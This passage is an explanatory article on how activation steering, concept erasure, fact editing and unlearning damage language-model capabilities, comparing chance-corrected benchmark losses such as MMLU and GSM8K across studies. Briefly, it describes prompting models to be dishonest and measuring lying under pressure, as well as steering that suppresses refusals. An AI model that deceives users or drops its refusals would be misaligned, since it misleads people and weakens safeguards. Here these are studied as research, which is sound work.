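# Which capabilities break first when a language model's internal representations are edited

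## What do these edits change, and what does it mean for an ability to break?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that stay fixed after training, and its activations, which are the intermediate results it computes for each input. Researchers can change both directly. They can shift the activations so that the model flatters its user less, remove the information that represents a concept, overwrite a fact, or adjust the weights until the model can no longer answer questions about dangerous viruses. An edit is a direct change like these that is meant to alter one behaviour or piece of knowledge, which is called the target.

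An edit can damage abilities other than the one it targets. A model edited to remove its knowledge of viruses may also get worse at school biology or arithmetic. Researchers call this collateral damage, and they look for it with control tasks, which are tests unrelated to the target that they run before and after the edit. The losses can differ a good deal between abilities. Knowing the pattern would help a developer decide what to re-test after an edit. It would also be evidence about how a network stores its abilities, since two abilities that regularly get worse together may well share some of the same mechanisms.

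### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, a list of numbers that may be hundreds long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, and neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. With h for the vector at one token and ℓ for the layer, the rule is:

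h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. No computation happens in the stream itself. Each block reads from the stream through a weight matrix and adds its output back, so whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it. A change to the stream at layer 10 can therefore affect every later layer.

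Attention moves information between tokens. It draws on the streams of the current token and all earlier ones, whereas the MLP works on the current token alone (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). In "The capital of France is", attention has to carry something about France to the last position before the model can produce "Paris". The MLP multiplies the stream vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the results (its neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) adopts a common reading in which the first matrix holds keys that detect patterns in the input and the second holds the values that the layer adds when a key matches. This reading is one reason people who want to change a stored fact usually edit the MLP weights.

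A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the neurons' results have to share those dimensions. The usual account of how they do this combines two ideas. The first is that each concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so the dot product of h with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The second, superposition, is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, which is possible only if some of the directions are not at right angles to each other. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat both ideas as hypotheses in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, because some representations are clearly not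 single directions, and neurons that respond to several unrelated things can arise without superposition.

If this account is even roughly right, pushing along one feature's direction also changes the readings of features whose directions overlap with it. For example, if the directions for formal tone and negative numbers each have length one and their dot product is 0.1, adding 20 units along the first shifts the reading along the second by 2. Such overlaps normally do little harm because only a few features are active at a time, but a large push along one direction at every token can do more.

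### Four kinds of edit

Activation steering adds a vector to the stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers usually compute the vector v by contrasting two sets of examples. To make a model less sycophantic, for instance, they run it on examples of standing by an answer and examples of caving in, average the activations for each set at a chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other. The coefficient α is the edit strength. The weights never change, so the original behavior returns as soon as researchers stop adding the vector.

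Concept erasure takes something away. In its simplest form it removes the part of h that lies along one direction r, a vector of length one:

h′ = h − r(r·h)

Afterwards the dot product of r with h′ is exactly zero, and a linear classifier that relied on r alone can no longer detect anything. Unlike in steering with a fixed αv, the size of the change depends on the input, and a token with no component along r is unchanged. Researchers can apply the formula temporarily while the model runs, or make the edit permanent by replacing each weight matrix W whose output goes to the stream with W − r(rᵀW), so that no layer can add anything along r. Suslik and colleagues apply this kind of subtraction to MLP weights with a multiplier on the subtracted term. A multiplier of 1 removes the component exactly. Larger values overshoot, but they often found these more effective.

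Model editing replaces one stored fact with another, and it changes the weights. Editors write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, give the example of correcting (Tim Cook, is the CEO of, Google) to (Tim Cook, is the CEO of, Apple). ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, is a well-known early method. It scrambles the prompt with noise, restores the clean activation of one MLP at a time, and picks the layer whose restoration does most to bring the old answer back. Then it changes that layer's output matrix by the product of two vectors:

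W′ = W + abᵀ

For an MLP activation k, the edited layer adds a(b·k) to its output. The edit works if b responds to the subject and a encodes the new answer, but the layer also adds some of a for every other input where b·k is not zero. Many edits together add a sum of such terms. In sequential editing, each edit starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so the number of edits serves as the edit strength.

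Unlearning has a whole body of knowledge as its target, with no single fact or direction to go for, so researchers train the model further. They need a forget set, text that contains the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, text on which the model should stay as it was. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which training then minimises:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

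The number λ sets the trade-off. One method, gradient difference, makes the forget text less probable and the retain text more probable. Another, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on the stream. It pushes the activations for forget text towards a fixed vector, typically a random one according to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), and keeps the activations for retain text close to those of the original model. Both methods change the weights permanently. In principle, the retain set is all the training data outside the forget set, but *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) notes that storage, privacy or access constraints usually make this impractical. It instead uses text on neighbouring subjects plus general text such as Wikipedia articles. The loss does not directly protect abilities that the substitute text never exercises.

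### The tests that stand for abilities

Researchers measure an ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. The table lists the benchmarks that matter most here. The guessing rates for the question-answering tests are the ones *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) uses for each format.

| Ability | Usual test | What the model has to do | Score from guessing |
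|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book recall | TriviaQA, Natural Questions Open | Write a short factual answer with no source in the prompt | 0 |
| Mixed knowledge | MMLU | Pick one of four answers, across school and professional subjects | 0.25 |
| Commonsense | HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible of four continuations | 0.25 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA | Pick one of five answers | 0.2 |
| Commonsense | WinoGrande | Decide which of two things a pronoun refers to | 0.5 |
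| Arithmetic word problems | GSM8K | Write out the working and a final number; only the number counts | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | LogiQA | Pick one of four answers about a short passage | 0.25 |
| Instruction following | IFEval | Meet checkable demands, such as a word limit | No fixed rate |
| Fluency | Perplexity or a judge | Predict ordinary text, or write text that a judge rates | None |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so higher is worse. The judge that grades a model's writing is usually another language model. In the steering benchmark from *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the judge gives 0 for text that is not fluent, 1 for text with noticeable errors and 2 for text with at most minor ones. On multiple-choice tests, the scoring software often just compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, so a model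 can do well without generating any text.

The capability labels given to benchmarks are imprecise. Li and colleagues classify TriviaQA as reading comprehension and score the answer against a context, which makes it closer to open-book recall, where the prompt supplies the source. Anyone comparing two TriviaQA scores has to check which version each researcher ran. Li and colleagues also vary the number of worked examples in the prompt, using eight for each GSM8K problem, seven for each CommonsenseQA question and none for TriviaQA. If an edit makes a model worse at using examples in its prompt, its GSM8K score could drop even if its arithmetic is unaffected.

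Most of these tests mix abilities. A GSM8K problem takes reading, some everyday knowledge, a plan and several correct sums in a row, while MMLU includes history questions that need recall and mathematics questions that need calculation. Kim and colleagues tried to separate the abilities that benchmarks depend on. They generated 2,000 questions for each of ten abilities, ranked a model's MLP weights by their importance for each ability, set the top 1.024% to zero, and measured the loss on ten benchmarks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K depended most on the weights for long-term knowledge and for relations between the entities in a text, and only moderately on those for quantitative reasoning. LogiQA depended more on temporal and commonsense reasoning than on deduction. Zeroing weights is itself an edit that causes collateral damage, and weights that matter for recalling facts may matter for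 many other things, so these results don't reliably show which abilities each benchmark requires. They are still good reason not to assume that a benchmark mainly tests the ability it is said to test.

### Retention

The simplest measure of damage is the score before the edit minus the score after it, which is how Yang and colleagues report side effects. This difference can mislead when comparing tests on which the unedited model scored differently. In Kim and colleagues' results, the unedited Llama model got 77.1% on CommonsenseQA and 17.9% on Natural Questions Open. An edit that destroyed both abilities would lower the CommonsenseQA score by about 57 points, because guessing gets 20%, and the Natural Questions Open score by fewer than 18.

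Retention, the score after the edit divided by the score before it, deals with the different starting heights. It still gives credit for guessing. Chance-corrected retention takes that credit out:

(after − chance) / (before − chance)

A value of 1 means no loss, and 0 means the model does no better than guessing. Suslik and colleagues use this ratio for multiple-choice questions and the plain ratio for open answers, where the two are equal because chance is zero. Kim and colleagues' impact score is one minus the same ratio.

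Correcting for chance can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model scores 85% on a four-choice commonsense test and 60% on open-ended arithmetic, and an edit lowers these scores to 55% and 36%. Plain retention is 0.65 for commonsense and 0.60 for arithmetic, so arithmetic looks more fragile. With the correction, commonsense retention is (0.55 − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25) = 0.50, while arithmetic stays at 0.60.

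The corrected figure is noisy when a model scores close to the guessing rate. A small model that scores 30% on a four-choice logic test is only five points above the 25% expected from guessing. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of that score is about 1.5 points, which is enough to change its retention by 0.3 even if the ability hasn't changed. Suslik and colleagues also clip their ratios to lie between 0 and 1, which is sensible for ranking methods but records an improvement as "unchanged".

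### What "breaks first" can mean

The claim that arithmetic breaks first may mean that it declines at a lower edit strength than any other ability. To show this, a researcher has to raise the strength step by step from zero, as Yang and colleagues do with steering coefficients and Li and colleagues do with the number of edits. The researcher also has to use the same threshold for every ability, such as retention below 0.9. Otherwise, the ability tested with the most questions is more likely to appear to break first, because a test with more questions can detect a smaller drop.

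The claim may instead mean that arithmetic declines most at one fixed strength. A study that reports a single setting can support only this version, which may disagree with the version about onset. For example, arithmetic might start to decline under weak steering and level off at a retention of 0.7, while factual recall holds up until steering is stronger and then drops to 0.2. Arithmetic started to decline first, but a researcher who tested only strong steering would conclude that recall broke first.

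The claim that arithmetic breaks first may also mean that it got worse in a larger share of studies than any other ability did. Counting studies lets researchers pool different kinds of edit. A steering coefficient of 4 and a hundred rewritten facts have no common scale, but a researcher can check whether arithmetic got worse after each. However, the count depends heavily on what people chose to test. Suslik and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all run MMLU, but none of them runs a test devoted to logical reasoning. The share for each ability should therefore be calculated from only the studies that tested it, and few tested logic.

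## What does activation steering damage?

Steering is well suited to finding which capabilities break first, because researchers can increase its strength in small steps without retraining the model. The most complete set of benchmark scores is from 2024 and covers two small models. In those scores, the capability that appears most damaged depends on the steering strength, the steering direction, and whether the scores are corrected for guessing.

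### Where a steering vector comes from

The two sets of examples used to compute a contrastive vector should differ in the target and little else. For *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in which the model plays an assistant that has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review. Each scenario has two system prompts that match except for a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers had the model answer under both prompts, averaged its activations over each answer, and trained a linear classifier to tell honest answers from dishonest ones. The classifier's weights give the direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, this direction was almost parallel to the difference between the average honest and average dishonest activations (mean cosine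 similarity 0.94). The classifier also gives a boundary value along the direction that separates honest activations from dishonest ones.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained on a model's activations, that finds directions without labelled examples. Its encoder turns each stream vector h into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature. To steer, researchers look for a feature that is active on text about the target and clamp it, fixing its activation at a chosen value c. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. The autoencoder took the stream after the sixth layer as input and had 24,576 features, of which 32 could be active at any token.

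No autoencoder rebuilds h perfectly, so the researchers added the missing part back after clamping. Because the decoder is a weighted sum, the whole edit then reduces to

h′ = h + (c − z)d

where z is the activation the feature would have had at that token and d is its direction. This is ordinary steering with a coefficient that varies by token, and it varies in an unhelpful way. Suppose c is 12. At a token where the refusal feature already stands at 9, clamping moves the stream by 3 units along d. At a token in an arithmetic problem, where the feature stands at 0, it moves the stream by the full 12. The text that has least to do with refusal gets the largest push.

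Adding a fixed vector αv is only slightly better. It shifts every token's representation by the same amount, so it disturbs the readings of overlapping features even on tokens where the target is irrelevant.

Rescaling may add to the harm. Llama, Phi-3 and Gemma models all scale the stream vector to a standard size before a block reads it. If h has length 10 and steering adds 20 units at right angles to it, the new length is √(10² + 20²), or about 22.4. Rescaling then shrinks everything the model had computed so far to 45% of the size it would have had without steering. Later blocks would have to recall facts and do arithmetic from this weaker signal, even if v overlapped with nothing. Neither explanation has direct experimental support here. O'Brien and colleagues call their observations "entirely phenomenological" and say the reason for the losses remains unclear.

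### One refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

To find their feature, O'Brien and colleagues asked Phi-3 Mini for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active during its refusal. Fifty-two features were active on at least two tokens. They clamped each one to 12 in turn, tested the model on 250 prompts from WildGuard (a collection of safe and unsafe requests), and kept the feature that raised refusals most.

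On the full WildGuard test, clamping the feature at 10 raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 58% to 91%, as intended, and clamping it at 12 raised them to 96%. But refusals of safe prompts also rose, from 6% to 41% at 10 and 68% at 12. Scores fell on all three control tasks, which were MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA (a test of whether a model avoids common misconceptions).

| Test | Unsteered | Clamp 10 | Clamp 12 | Plain retention at 12 | Chance-corrected retention at 12 |
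|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.80% | 58.62% | 35.98% | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.00% | 60.11% | 53.82% | 0.83 | 0.25, if guessing earns 50% |
| GSM8K | 82.50% | 69.98% | 35.56% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

At clamp 12, steering damaged mixed knowledge (MMLU) more than arithmetic (GSM8K) once scores are corrected for guessing. Guessing earns 25 points on MMLU. Subtracting them leaves 43.80 points before steering and 10.98 after, so MMLU kept a quarter of its corrected score. GSM8K needs no such correction, and it kept 43%. Without the correction, MMLU kept 52%, which makes arithmetic look like the weaker ability.

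Correcting for guessing changes the TruthfulQA result even more. The prompts show the model one statement at a time and ask whether it is true or false, so guessing earns 50% if true and false statements are about equally common. On that assumption, the steered model kept about a quarter of its ability here too. Its plain retention was as high as 0.83 only because the unsteered model's score was not far above 50%.

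The clamp must account for nearly all of the loss. The researchers found no refusals in any of the three benchmarks, so the model wasn't losing points by refusing harmless exam questions. The autoencoder also did little damage by itself. When the researchers passed the activations through it without clamping anything, MMLU slipped to 66.46% and GSM8K rose to 85.67%. A system prompt telling the model to be responsible left all three scores within about two points of where they started. Steering attention toward that prompt, by making 64 attention heads give it more weight, did more harm. It lowered MMLU to 56.3% and GSM8K to 69.1%, close to the figures for clamp 10.

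In percentage points, MMLU scores fell most in school history and least in college mathematics, which went from 35% to 30%. The small drop doesn't show that mathematical ability survived, because the unsteered model scored only ten points above guessing in college mathematics, and a 100-question test is too noisy to show how much of that margin was lost.

Among subjects on which the model started well, chance-corrected retention ranged from nothing to about two thirds:

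| MMLU subject | Unsteered | Steered | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school European history | 76.97% | 24.85% | 0.00 |
| Professional medicine | 73.53% | 26.10% | 0.02 |
| High school world history | 81.43% | 27.00% | 0.04 |
| Logical fallacies | 82.21% | 36.20% | 0.20 |
| World religions | 74.27% | 52.05% | 0.55 |
| Miscellaneous | 79.57% | 57.09% | 0.59 |
| Anatomy | 62.96% | 50.37% | 0.67 |

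Steering the refusal feature hurt scores on European history much more than on world religions, and the form of the questions is a more likely cause than their subject. MMLU's school history questions mostly quote a passage from a historical source, and its professional medicine questions describe a patient in detail, while the miscellaneous ones tend to be short trivia questions. If so, steering did less damage on short closed-book questions than on questions that require reading. Nobody has tested this by varying the length of the question while keeping the subject fixed. The steered model also chose answer C disproportionately often, which distorts every figure in the table to some degree.

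### The order depends on strength and direction

Clamp values of 10 and 12 are too high to show what declines first. O'Brien and colleagues also clamped the same feature together with a second refusal feature at lower values. With both at 4, MMLU fell from 68.80% to 65.79%, while GSM8K was 84.46%, slightly above its starting score. At 6, MMLU fell to 61.67%, a chance-corrected retention of 0.84, while GSM8K was less than a point below its starting score. With both at 12, MMLU was 25.97%, about chance level, and GSM8K was 8.34%. After correcting for guessing, MMLU declined earlier and ended lower than GSM8K in Phi-3 Mini.

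The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They clamped the better of two refusal features to 2.5, which can't be compared with the 12 used on Phi because each autoencoder has its own scale. MMLU fell from 67.95% to 59.09%, TruthfulQA from 68.71% to 64.59%, and GSM8K from 78.85% to 60.65%. Retention before correcting for chance is 0.87 for MMLU and 0.77 for GSM8K. The correction lowers MMLU retention to 0.79, which is still slightly higher than GSM8K's.

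Results at a single clamp value leave out most of what happened on Llama. The next table gives chance-corrected retention for the two refusal features across the range of clamp values. The main comparison used feature 28305.

| Clamp | Feature 28305: MMLU | Feature 28305: GSM8K | Feature 22992: MMLU | Feature 22992: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
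| 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 2.5 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| 3.0 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| 4.0 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

With feature 28305, MMLU is the first benchmark to fall below 0.9, at clamp 2, where GSM8K is still almost intact. The two are level at clamp 2.5. At clamp 3, the model has lost nine tenths of its GSM8K score but keeps about two thirds of its MMLU ability. MMLU therefore breaks first if judged by onset, but testing only at clamp 3 would suggest that arithmetic does, by a wide margin.

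Feature 22992 also mediates refusal in the same model, but clamping it affects the benchmarks differently. TruthfulQA falls first, while GSM8K and MMLU initially decline together. At clamp 2, TruthfulQA had lost ten points, GSM8K seven and MMLU three. At clamp 3, TruthfulQA was at 23.97%, far below the score expected from guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers to many of the questions.

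In both Llama runs, GSM8K scores declined little at first, then collapsed between clamps 2 and 3. MMLU scores declined more gradually with feature 28305, but with feature 22992 they also collapsed, one clamp unit later than GSM8K. Step-by-step solutions may well collapse first because one wrong step makes the answer wrong. Phi-3 Mini fits this pattern less well, since at clamp 12 it kept a larger share of its GSM8K ability than of its MMLU ability.

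### Would any push have done the same?

Amplifying a feature unrelated to safety can also damage a model's capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether refusal is a special case, since it is tied to safety training, by amplifying a Phi-3 Mini feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy whatever the question. This lowered benchmark scores more than amplifying refusal did. The model also wrote that the philosopher Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

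That leaves open whether the philosophy direction did harm because of what it represents or because the push was large. A random-direction control, which makes the same edit with a random vector of equal size, would test this, but the experiments on refusal and philosophy didn't include one. SteerScope, Yang and colleagues' steering benchmark, comes closer to such a control. It compares 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and up to 500 target concepts. For each concept, another model wrote 72 pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. The benchmark's random control uses the same answers but shuffles the labels that mark which ones contain the concept before taking the difference of averages.

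The figures below are for the 9-billion-parameter model. Each is a change in score on a scale from 0 to 2, with a language model as the judge. Each method runs at the strength that gave it the best overall score. "Other languages" is the average over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in target concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of fluency, other languages |
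|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR (learned vector, strength set per token) | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| RePS (vector trained on preferences) | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The vector from shuffled labels had almost no effect, which suggests that the damage depends on the vector's direction. But this vector may have been too short to do harm in any direction. Unless it is rescaled, the difference between two random halves of a dataset is likely to be shorter than the difference between two real groups.

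Weak steering gives better evidence that the effect depends on more than the size of the edit. Yang and colleagues found that some methods at low strength slightly improved MMLU scores on the smaller Gemma. When they reversed the direction and kept the size the same, the gains vanished or became losses. If only size mattered, both directions would have had the same effect.

Apart from the shuffled-label control, each steering vector in the table reduces relevance more than fluency. The steered model still writes decent sentences but answers the question less directly. Part of this comes from the target, since a model told to bring up an unrelated concept will drift off topic even if nothing inside it is damaged. But the written prompt has the same target and reduces relevance far less. For the difference of averages, the loss of relevance was nearly twice as large in the other languages as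 in English, so a developer who tests only in English could miss much of the damage.

### Eleven side effects in one number

Eleven of SteerScope's 15 metrics measure side effects. They include four standard capability tests: MMLU, SuperGLUE (eight language-understanding tasks), MATH (competition mathematics problems) and IFEval. Yang and colleagues track each of these across the full range of steering strengths, then average all eleven into one figure, where 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of each metric's range.

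By that figure, side effects generally grow as the target behaviour gets stronger. At its chosen strength, A-PSR had a side-effect score of 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger. On both models, any steering method that produced the target behaviour more strongly than a written prompt also caused more side effects. The researchers also tried a million random weightings of the eleven metrics instead of equal weights. When they drew weights evenly from all possible ones, the result for prompting held in more than 99.8% of draws on both models. Methods that train their steering vector generally did better than methods that take it directly from the activations.

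The average is less useful for identifying which ability is weakest. It does not correct for guessing, so it understates losses on multiple-choice tests relative to MATH. The tests also differ in format, since the scoring software compares the probabilities of the candidate answers for MMLU and SuperGLUE, whereas the model writes up to 1,024 tokens for MATH and IFEval. The mathematics problems are all from the easiest level, so they can't show whether hard reasoning fails before simple reasoning.

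Which methods look safest also depends on the metric. When Yang and colleagues ranked the methods by the harm they did on each metric, agreement between the rankings was mixed on the 2-billion-parameter model and generally stronger on the 9-billion-parameter one. They suggest that the larger model can solve harder questions that draw on several overlapping abilities, so one disturbance shows up in several tests. They also suggest that the smaller model scores too low on some tests to reveal a shared loss. If that is right, a ranking of abilities from a small model may partly reflect which tests it could do before steering.

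Another way to limit damage is to reject harmful settings in advance. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steer three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, then measure other behaviors across 18 datasets. Before testing, they discard any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1, where 0 would mean identical predictions. Their reasoning tests are ARC-C (school science questions), GPQA (expert-level questions) and LongBench v2 (questions about very long documents).

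Of the nine areas tested in *SteeringSafety*, social behaviours such as flattering the user were the most vulnerable, with losses of up to 76%. Suppressing refusal often lowered scores on everyday moral judgements, by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political opinions by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. A filter designed to catch general disturbance missed these shifts because it looks at predictions for the token right after an instruction, and a model can keep those nearly unchanged and still behave differently on a test of flattery or morality. Because of this filter, the paper's reasoning scores come from fairly gentle steering and are little guide to the effects at the strengths where Phi-3 Mini and Llama lost their arithmetic.

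### Steering only some tokens

If the trouble comes from pushing tokens that need no push, the obvious remedy is to leave them alone. Herbster and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They gave each model a malicious system prompt that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, and steered it back towards honesty or compassion in three ways:

- **Fixed steering** adds the same vector at every token.
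- **Steering to a target** leaves a token alone if its projection (its position along the direction) is already on the good side of the classifier's boundary. Otherwise it moves the token to one fixed point well inside the good side.
- **Mirror steering** also leaves good tokens alone. It moves each of the others by an amount proportional to its distance from the boundary.

Fixed steering, steering to a target and mirror steering can move the same token by very different amounts. Suppose honest answers average 1 along the direction, dishonest ones average −1, and the boundary is at 0. At the strength used for honesty on Llama, fixed steering adds four times the gap between the averages, so it moves every token by 8. Steering to a target moves a token to 36 standard deviations beyond the honest average, which is 8.2 if the standard deviation is 0.2. Mirror steering adds eight times the token's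 distance to the boundary. The three methods move a clearly dishonest token at −1 by similar amounts (8, 9.2 and 8), but they move a borderline token at −0.1 by 8, 8.3 and 0.8.

The difference matters because the classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest answers. Ordinary text is neither, so it may not fall on the honest side. In Llama-3.3-70B, the activations for neutral prompts, including MMLU questions, lie around or below the honesty boundary, so steering to a target moves many of them a long way.

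MMLU scores followed that geometry. The unsteered model scored 82.2%. For honesty, steering tokens to a target lowered the score to 65.8%, fixed steering lowered it by about 13 points, and mirror steering lowered it to 78.9%. Corrected for guessing, retention was 0.71 for target steering and 0.94 for mirror steering. For compassion, the score was 78.3% with target steering and 82.1% with mirror steering, while fixed steering lowered it by about 7 points. On Qwen, target steering for honesty did little damage to capabilities, so the same method can be safe or harmful depending on where neutral text lies in a model's representation space.

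Herbster and colleagues conclude that MMLU was the most sensitive of their three capability tests. The other two, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, use a language model to judge the quality of open-ended answers, and neither isolates arithmetic or logic. They found that steering hurt performance on factual multiple-choice questions more than general chat quality. A separate judge, scoring only for coherence, gave 87 out of 100 to steering to a target for honesty and 95 to the unsteered model with an honest system prompt. The setting that lowered the MMLU score by 16 points therefore met the researchers' requirement of keeping at least 90% of normal coherence, and reading a few outputs would not have revealed the problem.

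Mirror steering preserved the most capability, but it also raised honesty the least. Under the malicious prompt, honesty rose from 24 out of 100 to 62 with mirror steering, 75 with fixed steering and 77 with steering to a target. Some of mirror steering's advantage on MMLU may therefore come from a weaker edit. The gap in honesty was smaller on MASK, a separate benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. Scores rose from 53.6% without steering to 75.5% with mirror steering, 77.1% with fixed steering and 81.2% with steering to a target. A fair comparison would measure MMLU at equal levels of honesty.

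Steering only the tokens the model writes, and not the prompt, worked less well. Honesty on Llama then reached only 38 to 42 with any of the three methods. The researchers think steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer.

O'Brien and colleagues tried another way to make steering selective, multiplying the refusal feature's activation by a constant so that text that didn't activate the feature would be unaffected. Multiplying by 100 barely changed benchmark scores. Multiplying by 500 reduced MMLU accuracy to 1.8%, far below chance, which means the model had mostly stopped giving a valid letter. Even harmless exam questions activate the feature enough for a multiplier that large to disrupt the model's answers.

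### Steering only some prompts

Conditional steering is turned on or off once for each prompt. O'Brien and colleagues ran each prompt through a classifier before passing it to Phi-3 Mini, and clamped the refusal feature to 12 only when the classifier labeled the prompt unsafe. The original model processed all other prompts without steering.

| Setup | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
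|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.33% | 6.03% | 68.80% | 65.00% | 82.50% |
| Always steer | 96.02% | 68.36% | 35.98% | 53.82% | 35.56% |
| Steer only when flagged | 85.90% | 9.10% | 66.19% | 65.65% | 84.69% |

The refusal figures are from WildGuard. Conditional steering kept almost three quarters of the gain in refusals and avoided nearly all the damage. The small loss on MMLU probably comes from the classifier wrongly flagging some questions. Constant steering lowered the MMLU score by 32.8 points and conditional steering by 2.6, so if steering reduced accuracy on the flagged questions as much as on the average question, the classifier flagged about 8% of the test. The GSM8K score was two points higher than the unsteered model's, even though most of the problems should have bypassed the edit. A difference of that size on this test may just be variation between runs.

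The classifier misses some unsafe prompts, which is why refusals stopped at 86%, and attackers can write prompts to fool it. Conditional steering also doesn't make the edit more precise, so a flagged prompt still gets the full clamp, along with any damage it does to the model's knowledge and arithmetic. This hardly matters for refusal, because the model isn't supposed to answer. But a developer who steers for honesty or compassion needs correct answers from the steered model, and the classifier protects only the conversations in which steering is off.

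## What else goes when a concept is erased?

Unlike steering with a fixed vector, the simplest form of erasure doesn't change a token's representation if it has no component along the concept's directions. When it does, erasure also removes any other information that shares those directions. Methods that remove more directions are likely to remove more of this other information, and the two best-known methods differ enormously in how many directions they remove.

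### Removing one classifier after another

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which begins by training a linear classifier to detect the concept from the activations. Let w be the classifier's weights, scaled to length one. Subtracting w(w·x) from every activation x gives every input the same score, so this classifier can no longer tell them apart. A second classifier trained on the altered activations can usually still detect the concept, though less accurately. INLP removes that classifier's direction too, and repeats the process until a new classifier does no better than guessing or it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

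INLP usually needs more than one round. It often uses a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on the examples closest to it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) points out that examples deeper inside each class then have no influence on the direction INLP removes, so a new classifier may still separate them easily. The paper's alternative, mean projection, removes the difference between the average activation with the concept and the average without it. For a concept with two values, this removes one direction in a single step.

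Erasing each additional direction removes a dimension from the model's representation, along with anything else the model encoded there. These directions also capture more than the target concept. According to *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), it is difficult to train any classifier that ignores features merely correlated with its target. A gender classifier trained on CVs will rely partly on profession, so removing its direction also removes some information about profession.

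*LEACE* (2023), a paper by Nora Belrose and colleagues, shows how quickly the number of removed dimensions grows. They erased 18 part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on) from BERT, an older Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, yet a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. The paper's own method removed only 17 dimensions and left no tag information that a linear classifier could use.

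### The smallest change that works

That method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), rests on a simple equivalence. A linear classifier can learn nothing about a concept exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. LEACE makes the averages equal while moving the activations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

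- x is the original activation vector, r(x) is the edited one, and μ is the average activation.
- W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and their coordinates are uncorrelated. It is the pseudoinverse of the square root of their covariance matrix.
- P is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ, where Σ holds the covariances between the activations and the concept labels. These columns give the whitened directions that correlate with the concept.
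- W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W and undoes the rescaling.

Read from right to left, the formula centres the activation, whitens it, picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and converts that part back to the original scale. The edit then subtracts this part from x.

### When the concept overlaps with something useful

Even the smallest edit that erases a concept can damage a feature that correlates with it. Suppose a model represents each of 100 CVs by two numbers, one for gender and one for profession, and most of the nurses are women and most of the surgeons are men.

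| CV | Number of CVs | Before (gender, profession) | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
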